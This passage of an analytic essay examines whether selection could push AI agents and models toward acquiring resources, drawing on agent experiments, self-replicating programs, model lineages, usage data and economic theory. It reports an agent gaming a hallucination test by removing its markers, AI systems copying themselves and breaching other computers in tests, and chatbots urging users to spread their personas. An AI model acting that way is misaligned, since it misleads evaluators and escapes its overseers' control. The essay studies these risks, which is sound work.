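These habits also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Adding one sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, so they are imprecise. Still, a habit this sensitive to wording may not survive many rounds of prompt editing.

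*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) did include inherited differences. In one run, offspring inherited a mix of their parents' attributes, such as strength and speed, with small random changes. But the run produced only three offspring in 40 turns, far too few to show selection.

### How little a copier has to do

Much simpler programs better show how little competence selection requires. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that copied itself inside a simulated computer called Tierra. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), its mutated descendants competed for processor time and memory, and some became parasites, which had lost the instructions for copying and ran their neighbours' instead. The parasites could do less than their ancestors, but they were quicker to copy because they were shorter.

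Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program by hand. *Computational Life* (2024) started with random programs that couldn't copy themselves and let them run and alter one another. Nobody scored the programs or chose which ones to keep. Self-copying programs tended to appear anyway, even without random mutations.

A follow-up by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, explains how this happens. Each program is a string of 64 bytes. The computer repeatedly picks two strings at random, joins them and runs the result as one program, during which either half can overwrite the other. It then separates them. The first self-copying program appeared after about 2.5 million of these pairings on average.

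Pure chance would also have produced a self-copier. About one in 29 million completely random strings could copy itself. When Knierim and colleagues made working commands more common and gave the programs a better chance of starting in the right place, about one in 94,000 could. They counted a string as a self-copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survived five rounds of copying, so the copies didn't have to be perfect.

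Self-copying programs can appear without spreading. Some died out before they became common, as new variants in a small population often do. When the researchers stopped programs from building long strings out of pieces that had already been copied, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. If programs only mutate and never overwrite one another, no copier can spread.

A self-copying program therefore doesn't need goals, plans or an intelligent designer. But its advantage is enormous, because it starts out among programs that can't copy themselves. Even among the digital organisms that demonstrated the survival of the flattest, the advantage in copying speed was more than 50%.

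### The designs compared

| | Strength of selection | Neutral control | Inheritance | Could agents strategise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Strong, around 0.2 per round for a winning lineage | Yes, ten runs | A model rewrote the prompt at every copy; fidelity unknown | No |
| Huynh and colleagues | Varied by calculation, from weak to very strong | By calculation | Exact, by assumption | About the game, not about copying |
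| Willis and colleagues | Roughly 0.01 to 0.025 per generation in groups of 64 | None, but the neutral result is known | 99.5% for model and attitude; new strategy each time | About the game, not about copying |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strong, half the agents removed each generation | None | New agents read the survivors' strategies | Yes, they knew who would survive |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Not measured | None | Same model and starting prompt for all | Yes, they knew what copies cost |
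| Knierim and colleagues | Very strong once a copier appears | Random programs that don't interact | Inexact, at least 48 of 64 bytes | No |

The first row is the best evidence that selection can change language-model agents without planning by them, but the change required a large advantage. The third row has advantages of a realistic size, but they come from a simulated imitation rule rather than from agents that turned resources into copies. No study in the table combines a small advantage with a measured link between resources and growth.

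### A test with a small advantage

The missing experiment would give agents a small, known growth advantage for acquiring resources and repeat this at several population sizes. Half the agents could inherit an instruction to request more computing time than their tasks need. The experimenters would convert some of the extra time into additional copies of these agents, adjusting how much they convert until the requesting agents left 1% more copies than the others. They would count the copies to confirm the 1% difference.

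For two versions that each start with half the population, Kimura's formula simplifies to a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−N*s*)) that the better one wins. The table gives this chance for *s* = 0.01 and about how many runs it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% at the 5% significance level.

| Population | Chance that the better version wins | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 790 |
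| 100 | 73% | 35 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 6 |

With a 1% advantage and 20 agents, each run would last about 28 generations on average, so 790 runs would require about 440,000 agent-generations. Pilgrim and colleagues used 15,000 agent-rounds in their whole experiment. If the advantage were 10%, about 11 runs would be enough.

The experiment would also need a control in which the same agents request extra time but get no additional copies from it. Any change in that control would come from drift or from the rewriting of prompts. The experimenters could measure fidelity by checking how many offspring still request extra time after each round of copying. Losses above about 1% would cancel the advantage.

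The experimenters could then stop fixing the advantage and let it depend on how well the agents acquire resources. They would give a weaker and a stronger model the same instruction, and operators would delete any agent they caught taking too much. If the instruction spread among agents running on either model, acquiring resources would benefit even clumsy systems. If it spread only among agents running on the stronger model, the selection argument would require some of the competence it is supposed to do without.

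## Do deployed AI systems meet the conditions for selection?

In 2025, the website Hugging Face hosted 1.86 million AI models that anyone could download, and many of the models' pages named an earlier model that the developer had started from. Researchers can use these records to check Lewontin's conditions outside the laboratory, at least for openly shared models. For chatbots whose developers keep the weights private, the best evidence is how much people use them.

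### Family trees of models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees of models from the Hugging Face records. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models. Developers made 18 of them directly from IBM's original, and only two of those 18 have descendants. In other families, some lines are almost 40 generations long. So the models vary, and some leave far more descendants than others.

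To look for inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata labels, such as licence, languages and task. Fine-tuned models resembled their relatives much more than they resembled models picked at random. That roughly meets Godfrey-Smith's standard for inheritance, at least for the labels.

But two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Occasional copying errors wouldn't produce this pattern. Suppose 85% of children keep a label and the rest switch to the same new label. A child then matches its parent 85% of the time, but two siblings match each other only about 75% of the time. If 70% of children switch, a child matches its parent 30% of the time and its sibling 58% of the time. Siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only when more than half of the children make the same change,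 or when the same developer makes several of the siblings.

Some of these common changes are just paperwork. About 30% of derivative models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which probably comes from the software that developers use for fine-tuning. Others are more substantial:

- Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, mostly from commercial or restrictive terms to more permissive ones.
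- Tasks changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks, from basic processing of text or speech towards classification and reinforcement learning.
- Fine-tuned models usually listed fewer languages than their parents, and the change was mostly towards English.
- The documentation of a child was about half as long as its parent's.

If fine-tuning removed a habit of taking extra resources as often as developers change licences when they fine-tune models, the habit would need an advantage of about 18% per generation to persist. But a developer can change a licence by editing one line of text, so the rate of licence changes is a poor guide to how well fine-tuning preserves behaviour.

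Laufer and colleagues suggest that the trends reflect market pressure or developers' habits. In the Price equation, a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term, so the shift towards English could happen even if every model had the same number of children. To find selection, one would have to check whether English-only models have more children than the others.

### Estimating *s* from usage shares

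If a chatbot's share of use rises from 10% to 20% in a year, its odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4. The logarithm of the odds goes up by 0.81, so its selection coefficient against all its rivals together is 0.81 per year, or about 0.07 per month.

With several rivals, comparing two products at a time is better because the ratio of their shares doesn't depend on which other products are counted. The next table uses the analytics company Similarweb's estimates of website visits, published in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* and Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). The last two rows give *s* per month since the previous column's date.

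| | May 2025 | October 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77.6% | 71.8% | 53.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini | 7.3% | 13.6% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | About 8% | 9.6% |
| *s*, Gemini against ChatGPT | | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| *s*, Claude against ChatGPT | | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

These advantages are much larger than the 1% in many of the earlier examples, but they didn't last. If Gemini had kept its advantage of 0.14 a month, it would have overtaken ChatGPT around October 2026. Instead, it fell slightly further behind over the summer. ChatGPT lost share for most of this period, but its monthly visits rose from 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September.

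The estimates also depend on what counts as use. These figures leave out mobile apps, but the marketing agency Graphite included them in a count for July to September 2026. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 81.4% of visits in that count, Claude 6.8% and Gemini 5%.

Missing a constant fraction of a product's visits doesn't affect *s*, because the fraction cancels when we compare two dates. But if a fifth of ChatGPT's website visits moved to its app, Gemini would appear to gain 0.22 on ChatGPT even though nobody had switched chatbots.

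### Which trait caused the growth?

Even a perfect estimate of *s* wouldn't show which trait caused it. Gemini's rise coincided with the release of its Gemini 3 model in late 2025, but Infobae also credits distribution through Google's other products. The Decoder likewise thinks Google is almost certainly steering people to Gemini from Android and its search engine. Claude's growth sped up in early 2026, after its developer, Anthropic, ran Super Bowl ads promoting it as ad-free. Weeks later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart.

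Several of these possible causes are features of the company that sells a model, not of the model itself, so a copy of the same weights under another name would not inherit them.

With only two products to compare, we can't tell which of their differences affected growth. If Gemini requested more access to users' files than ChatGPT did, the table would be equally consistent with those requests helping Gemini, hurting it or making no difference. A developer could test the effect by giving a random half of new users a version that requests more access and comparing how many in each half still use it six months later.

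Timing can also give a model an advantage that its descendants can't inherit. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use hundreds of models through one account. Most customers who tried a given model soon stopped using it. But about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active five months later, a much larger share than among customers who started in later months. *State of AI* proposes that a model keeps such customers if it is the first to solve their problem, because they then build their systems around it. If so, an identical model released six months later might not keep its customers.

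### Cheap models that users can modify

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide a clearer case of selection by users. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, compared open-weight models only with each other and found that the Chinese share of use on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, an *s* of about 0.32 per month. In August 2026, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reported that Chinese models had also become the majority choice among the service's American business customers.

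Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated why American companies were adopting these models. In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, the committees' chairmen mentioned competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The committees gave much the same reasons in their later report, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

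Like the livestock in Boudry and Friederich's comparison, these lineages came to use more resources because people found them useful, not because the models sought resources.

The effect of price is hard to separate from that of quality, however. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the expensive models on OpenRouter included some of the most capable ones, so this comparison probably understates how much price matters when two models are equally good.

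Lambert and Brand note that the Chinese models' lead in performance was much smaller than their lead in use. They suggest that a slightly better model can attract most users because people choose whichever open model is best. If so, a small lead in performance can produce a large *s*.

The same lineage can do well by one measure and badly by another. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models had 37.4% of open-model use on OpenRouter. A year later, none of them was among the ten most used models, the only ones included in that count. Yet in February 2026, developers based 11% of new derivative models on Llama. They based 69% on Alibaba's Qwen family, up from 1% in January 2024, although DeepSeek's models led in use on OpenRouter. Download counts can also mislead, because a company may download a model once and run it for millions of people, while automated tests may download a small model repeatedly.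 The number of derivatives also doesn't show how many kept any particular trait of the original.

Growth also depends on who is choosing. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that in 2026, after adjustment for other differences, 37.1% of published papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Politics can also reverse a model's advantage in a way that no change in its behavior would fix. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built one of its models on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. According to Mint, it has since told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

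### Personas that users copy

Users can also spread a chatbot's persona, which is much smaller than a model. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, and perhaps thousands, whose owners believed that they had "awakened" a chatbot. The chatbots had taken on similar personas that were fascinated by spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Many users then posted "seeds", which are prompts meant to produce such a persona in other people's chatbots, or "spores", which are files that describe a particular persona so that someone can recreate it. The users often moved a persona to another company's model, in many cases at the chatbot's suggestion.

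This is probably the closest that deployed systems have come to turning acquired resources into copies. A persona gained a person's time and Reddit account, and that person used them to distribute prompts that produced more such personas. Lopez compares the process to biological parasitism, which doesn't require the parasite to intend anything.

Lopez tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them produced the right sort of persona. If each attempt has an even chance of working, a seed will keep spreading only if each person it works for gets more than two others to try it, on average. Lopez doesn't estimate how many others each person got to try a seed, or whether some seeds spread faster because of their wording. The growth of these personas may also have depended on a single company. Most cases began with GPT-4o, and Lopez suspects that an update to it in late March 2025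 set off the surge in April.

Similar personas need not be copies of one another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary procedure in the laboratory to find prompts that spread ideas from one AI agent to another. Themes such as consciousness and resonance kept appearing, largely regardless of which idea the prompt was meant to spread. Two Reddit users could therefore end up with similar personas because their chatbots share a tendency to produce them.

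Copying is easier to establish when the exact text survives. The prompt behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, leaked in early 2023. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) used the leaked prompt to recreate the persona on 12 models. For comparison, it also tested the same models with a prompt that consisted only of the words "You are Sydney". Any resemblance to the original in that case would have to come from training, perhaps from text that people had written about Sydney. A persona could therefore pass to new models through both copied prompts and training data. Sydney's survival doesn't show that it outcompeted other personas, though, since researchers chose to revive it.

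### Copying without people

In tests, AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues cite these results in their reply to Boudry and consider the threat urgent, but they cite no AI population that sustains itself outside a test. They add that the ability to self-copy is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

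A successful test shows that a system can copy itself, but a population lasts only if each copy makes at least one more, on average, before someone deletes it or its server shuts down. If each copy makes only half a copy on average, the line started by a single escaped system will die out after an average of two copies in total, including the original.

### Measuring the conditions

The "evolvability risk assessment" that Rana and Singh propose would check a deployment for five properties:

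1. The system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist in later versions.
3. Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification creates new variants.
4. Rewards, benchmarks, market success or the evasion of controls favour some variants over others.
5. The system has access to its surroundings through browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's procedures.

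The second, third and fourth properties closely match Lewontin's conditions. Most commercial AI products have them to some degree, so recording only whether a product has them would hardly distinguish one product from another. The other two properties matter more for whether a population could keep growing after people stopped copying it.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of changes to prompts, memories, tools and models. They would allow a release only if the system met thresholds, such as being unable to acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and having a developer who can revoke each variant. They present no data and don't explain how to score the five properties.

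Lineage records could show whether a trait is above the fidelity threshold described earlier. Suppose 200 of a firm's 1,000 agents habitually request more access than they need. The records show that these 200 leave an average of 1.05 copies each, against 1.00 for the others, and that 92% of their copies keep the habit. Because 1.05 × 0.92 is about 0.97, the habit will decline unless something keeps reintroducing it.

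The firm would need about 20 generations of records for an 80% chance of detecting the 5% difference, if the number of copies that each agent leaves varies as much as in the standard model of drift. The records would also have to be complete. Laufer and colleagues could trace only the relationships that developers had logged on Hugging Face. Two sizes of the same Qwen model are often listed there as separate originals, so they appear unrelated in the study's family trees.

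## Does selection produce near-optimal systems in the end?

Selection can begin among systems that are far from optimal, but if it continues long enough, near-optimal systems might be the only ones left. Economists have argued about the same possibility for firms since 1950. Their models usually assume that firms maximise profits, although no manager knows enough about future costs and demand to do so. Some economists therefore proposed that competition removes the firms that fall short and leaves the ones that maximise profits.

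### Firms that behave as if they maximised

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing how the travellers think. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the traffic shifts even though nobody has changed route.

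Alchian concluded that a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if a larger profit was possible. Suppose three firms reinvest everything they earn, and their returns are 3%, 1% and −2% a year. The third shrinks and the first comes to dominate, even if a pricing rule that nobody has tried would earn 20%.

Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. Alchian repeats the mathematician Émile Borel's example of a million pairs of Parisians who toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

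In 1953, Milton Friedman made a stronger claim, which *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes and then tests. Friedman argued that a firm will gain resources and expand when its behaviour happens to match profit maximisation, and lose resources when it doesn't, whatever determines that behaviour. On this argument, economists can treat the surviving firms as if they had maximised profits.

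Edith Penrose objected to Alchian's version, arguing that competition itself depends on people who seek profits. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian replied that selection acts on the profits firms actually make, whether or not the firms sought them.

Sidney Winter's 1964 critique was more damaging to Friedman. According to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), Winter tried to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour maximisers. Some of the requirements are familiar from Lewontin's conditions. A firm's behaviour has to persist, because a firm that finds the best price by luck this year may miss it next year. Profits have to lead to expansion, which they won't if the owners spend them. And some firm has to be already maximising profits, or nearly so, before selection can favour it.

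Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which maximisers do take over by reinvesting their earnings. But Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that the model holds prices fixed and gives every firm access to the same technology. Nelson and Winter themselves warned that the most profitable rule might depend on market conditions.

In their 2002 paper, Blume and Easley let prices change. Under reasonable conditions, only profit-maximising firms kept any capital in the long run, as Friedman expected, but the economy could remain inefficient forever. When one kind of firm grows, its output rises and its price falls, which can make another kind more profitable. If prices respond strongly enough, firms grow and shrink in cycles and never settle at the efficient sizes. So a population of systems can be wasteful even if every surviving system is good at what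 it does.

Alchian also doubted that trial and error would lead to an optimum. He compared it to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to climb down first or jump to another rock to reach the top of the mound. People who improve a prompt by small edits have the same problem if the prompt has to get worse before it can get much better.

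### When a careful investor loses to a simple rule

Financial markets are a sharper test because economists can calculate exactly what a rational investor would do. Suppose 70% of years are sunny and the rest are rainy, and investors divide their savings between two assets. The first pays its holders a total of 2 million credits in a sunny year and nothing in a rainy one. The second pays a total of 1 million in a rainy year and nothing in a sunny one. Holders share each payout in proportion to what they spent on the asset.

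If everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, wealth shares follow the same equation as the coin-tossing lineages described earlier. An investor who always puts 70% into the sunny asset has the highest long-run growth rate. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if one investor's rule has a higher expected growth in wealth share than every other investor's, that investor eventually owns everything.

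Another investor knows the odds exactly but fears being poor. If her wealth next year is w, her satisfaction is −1/w, so halving her wealth hurts her more than doubling it helps. When followers of the Kelly rule own nearly everything, she maximises her expected satisfaction by putting about 62% into the sunny asset and the rest into the rainy one, because rainy years are the lean ones. Her growth regret is 0.013 per year, so her wealth halves relative to theirs about every 53 years.

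Another investor puts 65% into the sunny asset out of habit. His regret is only 0.0056, so his wealth gradually outgrows hers, though he calculates nothing. She has made no mistakes, but she is maximising her satisfaction rather than the growth of her wealth, and the market selects for growth.

The result changes if investors also choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately then prosper most and drive out the others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event. Survival in these economies depends on patience as well as accuracy, but not on attitudes to risk.

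When years are independent, an investor's prospects depend on the logarithm of their discount factor minus the growth regret of their beliefs. Suppose one investor knows that 70% of years are sunny and has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives −0.051. Another wrongly believes the figure is 60% but has a discount factor of 0.98, which gives −0.042. The second investor ends up with all the wealth because −0.042 is higher.

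If markets are incomplete, investors with accurate beliefs can lose out to equally patient investors with less accurate ones. In an example that Blume and Easley describe in their survey, optimists push up the price of an asset so far that rational investors prefer to spend their money now. Saving less is the right choice for the rational investors, but it eventually causes them to vanish from the market.

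*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) reached a similar conclusion about games. In its model, some players inherit a fixed strategy, while others inherit a rule of choosing the best reply to the previous round. These optimisers need not drive out players with a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

### What the positive results need

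Fisher's theorem guarantees improvement only if copies are exact and each type's fitness is constant. Even then, the gains shrink as selection uses up the variance in fitness. When the heavy users in the earlier example made up 20% of the company's agents, average fitness rose by 0.036 in a generation. Once they make up 99%, it rises by only 0.0017.

The theorem also fails if a type's fitness depends on what the others do. In the Hawk–Dove game, the average payoff fell by half as grabbers spread, although selection favoured them at every step. Copying errors can also cancel the gain from selection while a population is still far below the best possible fitness.

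Harris proves a locking result, in which average fitness approaches the highest reachable value even if redesigns are large. That value can be a limit that no single program attains. In one of his examples, successive designs have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the average approaches 1.

A program is reachable only if the initial designs or their descendants would sometimes propose it, so the "highest reachable" can be well short of the "best possible".

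The theorem doesn't give a timescale for this. If the two best locked lines have fitnesses of 1.50 and 1.49, the better one needs about 1,370 generations to go from 1% to 99% of their combined total. The upper limit on fitness also matters. Without one, a large share of the population can be nearly useless at any given time, because each exceptionally fit new program might have mostly poor descendants.

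### Why selection weakens near the top

Harris's model has no drift, since it tracks expected amounts. In a finite population, drift makes the last steps towards an optimum the hardest, because small deviations from the optimum reduce fitness very little.

In the coin-tossing model, a lineage grows fastest if it chooses action a with a probability of p, the chance that a succeeds. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage that chooses a with a slightly different probability, f, has a growth regret of about

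(f − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

Halving the deviation therefore reduces the loss in growth rate to a quarter. With p = 0.7, the denominator is 0.42, so a deviation of 0.1 lowers the growth rate by roughly 0.02 per generation and a deviation of 0.01 lowers it by 0.00024. A lineage that chooses a 69% of the time has 99.7% of the best possible growth rate.

Drift outweighs an advantage when N × *s* is well below 1, so an advantage of 0.00024 is effectively neutral in populations much smaller than about 4,000. The next table shows the deviation at which N × *s* equals 1. At that deviation, the better of two versions that start with equal shares wins about 73% of the time, but the outcome quickly approaches chance as the deviation gets smaller.

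| Effective population | Deviation from 0.7 | Growth lost per generation | Share of the best growth rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0006 | 0.000001 | More than 99.99% |

A population has to be a hundred times larger to get ten times closer to the optimum. But if near-optimal means within 5% of the best growth rate, an effective population of only about 250 is enough in this model, given suitable variants and a few thousand generations.

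The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch uses the same reasoning to explain why living things still make errors when they copy their DNA. According to his drift-barrier hypothesis, selection improves copying accuracy until the advantage of any further improvement is too small to overcome genetic drift. Species with large effective populations should therefore copy their DNA more accurately than species with small ones.

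If the effective population for AI depends on the number of independent decisions about what to copy, the drift barrier could be far from the optimum for some traits. In this model, with only 20 such decisions, drift could outweigh selection even against differences that reduce growth by more than half of the best rate. Customers might bring a prompt close to its optimum while a few developers leave much larger flaws in the underlying weights.

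This model has another source of noise besides drift, because every member of a lineage faces the same environment. A lineage that chooses *a* 70% of the time gains 0.014 in log-odds on one that chooses it 69% of the time when *a* succeeds, and loses 0.033 when *b* succeeds. These swings don't shrink as the population grows. The 70% lineage's average advantage takes about 8,500 generations to match the typical accumulated swing, which is 23 years with daily copying and more than 4,000 years with a new release every six months.

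### Systems that learn and search

AI systems can improve without selection. Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population might adapt after the environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the lineages' shares of the population change. In Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing a fraction λ of its gap from the optimum in each generation and passing on the improvement. In agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted lineage first generates several variants of itself, an evaluator picks the best, and that variant then learns in the same way.

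In the simulation, the best probability of choosing *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Learning closes a tenth of the gap per generation, and each variant closes a random fraction of it, up to half.

| Mechanism | Generations until growth regret falls to 1% of its starting value |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
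| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow partly because a better lineage starts out rare. Learning avoids this delay because the majority can improve without being replaced.

Lo and Zhao prove that the three mechanisms have this order in the long run if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the initial growth advantage of the better lineage. In the simulation, the threshold is 0.078. If learning closed only a twentieth of the gap per generation, selection would be faster in the long run. Learning would still reach the 1% mark in about 45 generations, because it doesn't depend on the growth of a rare lineage.

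Near the optimum, learning can outpace selection by closing only a tiny fraction of the remaining gap each generation. For a lineage at 0.69 when the best value is 0.70, the threshold is about 0.024%. Learning could therefore improve AI systems beyond a drift barrier that would stop selection.

However, the model understates how hard this would be, because its evaluator can always identify the variant closest to the optimum. Estimating the odds from the environment with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,100 observations. A system that can observe thousands of outcomes a day might do this quickly, but one that learns only from yearly market results could not.

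### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the growth-optimal probability is 0.60 again, but the evaluator compares variants with a target of 0.65. A lineage that starts at 0.40 and creates one variant per generation typically passes 0.60 after about four generations and is within 0.01 of 0.65 after about eight, having improved at every step by the evaluator's measure.

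If the evaluator's target is wrong, generating more variants only gets a lineage to that target sooner. Selection can correct the error if a better lineage exists, but the growth advantage of 0.60 over 0.65 is only 0.0054 per generation. A lineage that starts at one in 10,000 would need about 1,700 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator's target were 0.61, the correction would take about 44,000 generations, because small errors reduce growth so little.

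A similar flaw has appeared in the evaluation of a real research system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score well. Lo and Zhao recount how one agent earned a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use (claiming to have used tools that it hadn't) by removing the markers the test relied on, without solving the original problem.

### Optimal for growth or for a goal?

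In Lo and Zhao's example, the growth-optimal behaviour is also the intended one. But the mathematics is the same if the evaluator is right about what people want and a different behaviour grows fastest. If a developer trains its systems towards 0.65 because users need that, and 0.60 grows faster, the same 1,700 generations of selection would gradually undo that training.

A policy can be optimal in at least three senses: for the AI system's goals, for its developer's goals, or for the growth of its lineage. Suppose an assistant's goal is to give the most accurate answers possible, so its best policy is to request extra server time on every task. Its developer also cares about the server bill and would prefer requests on 10% of tasks. The lineage might grow fastest at 30%, where customers notice the better answers but don't yet mind the cost. Selection would tend to raise the rate in a lineage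 that starts at 10% and lower it in one that starts at 100%.

Pursuing a goal perfectly can even cause a system to fail. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners. The best policy pays out so much that the firm's reserves never exceed a certain level, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. A firm that paid out less could last longer.

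Harris similarly separates an AI program's fitness from its benefit to people. If the average benefit of programs with a given fitness has upper and lower limits and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's average benefit approaches that of programs with the highest reachable fitness, which could be low. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, rare failures could outweigh everything else even when almost the whole population has the highest fitness.

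The optimality theorems about power-seeking apply to policies that are optimal for an agent's own goal, and are based on how many possible goals favour keeping options open. Selection for growth doesn't draw from a range of goals, so even if it produced growth-optimal systems, we couldn't infer from that count whether they sought power.

Growth-optimal systems may not be goal-directed either. A lineage whose members choose action a 70% of the time is optimal for growth while that action succeeds in 70% of generations. If its success rate fell to 30%, the members would still choose it 70% of the time, like Alchian's travellers after the petrol had moved, whereas an agent that planned for growth would change its behaviour. We can predict which systems survive in a stable environment by treating them as if they maximised growth, but this doesn't show that the survivors could pursue growth by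 other means.

Optimal growth also doesn't always involve taking more resources. If taking extra server time loses a lineage more copies than it gains, as it did for the less efficient of the firm's two assistants, the growth-optimal system doesn't take it, and prolonged selection would remove the habit.
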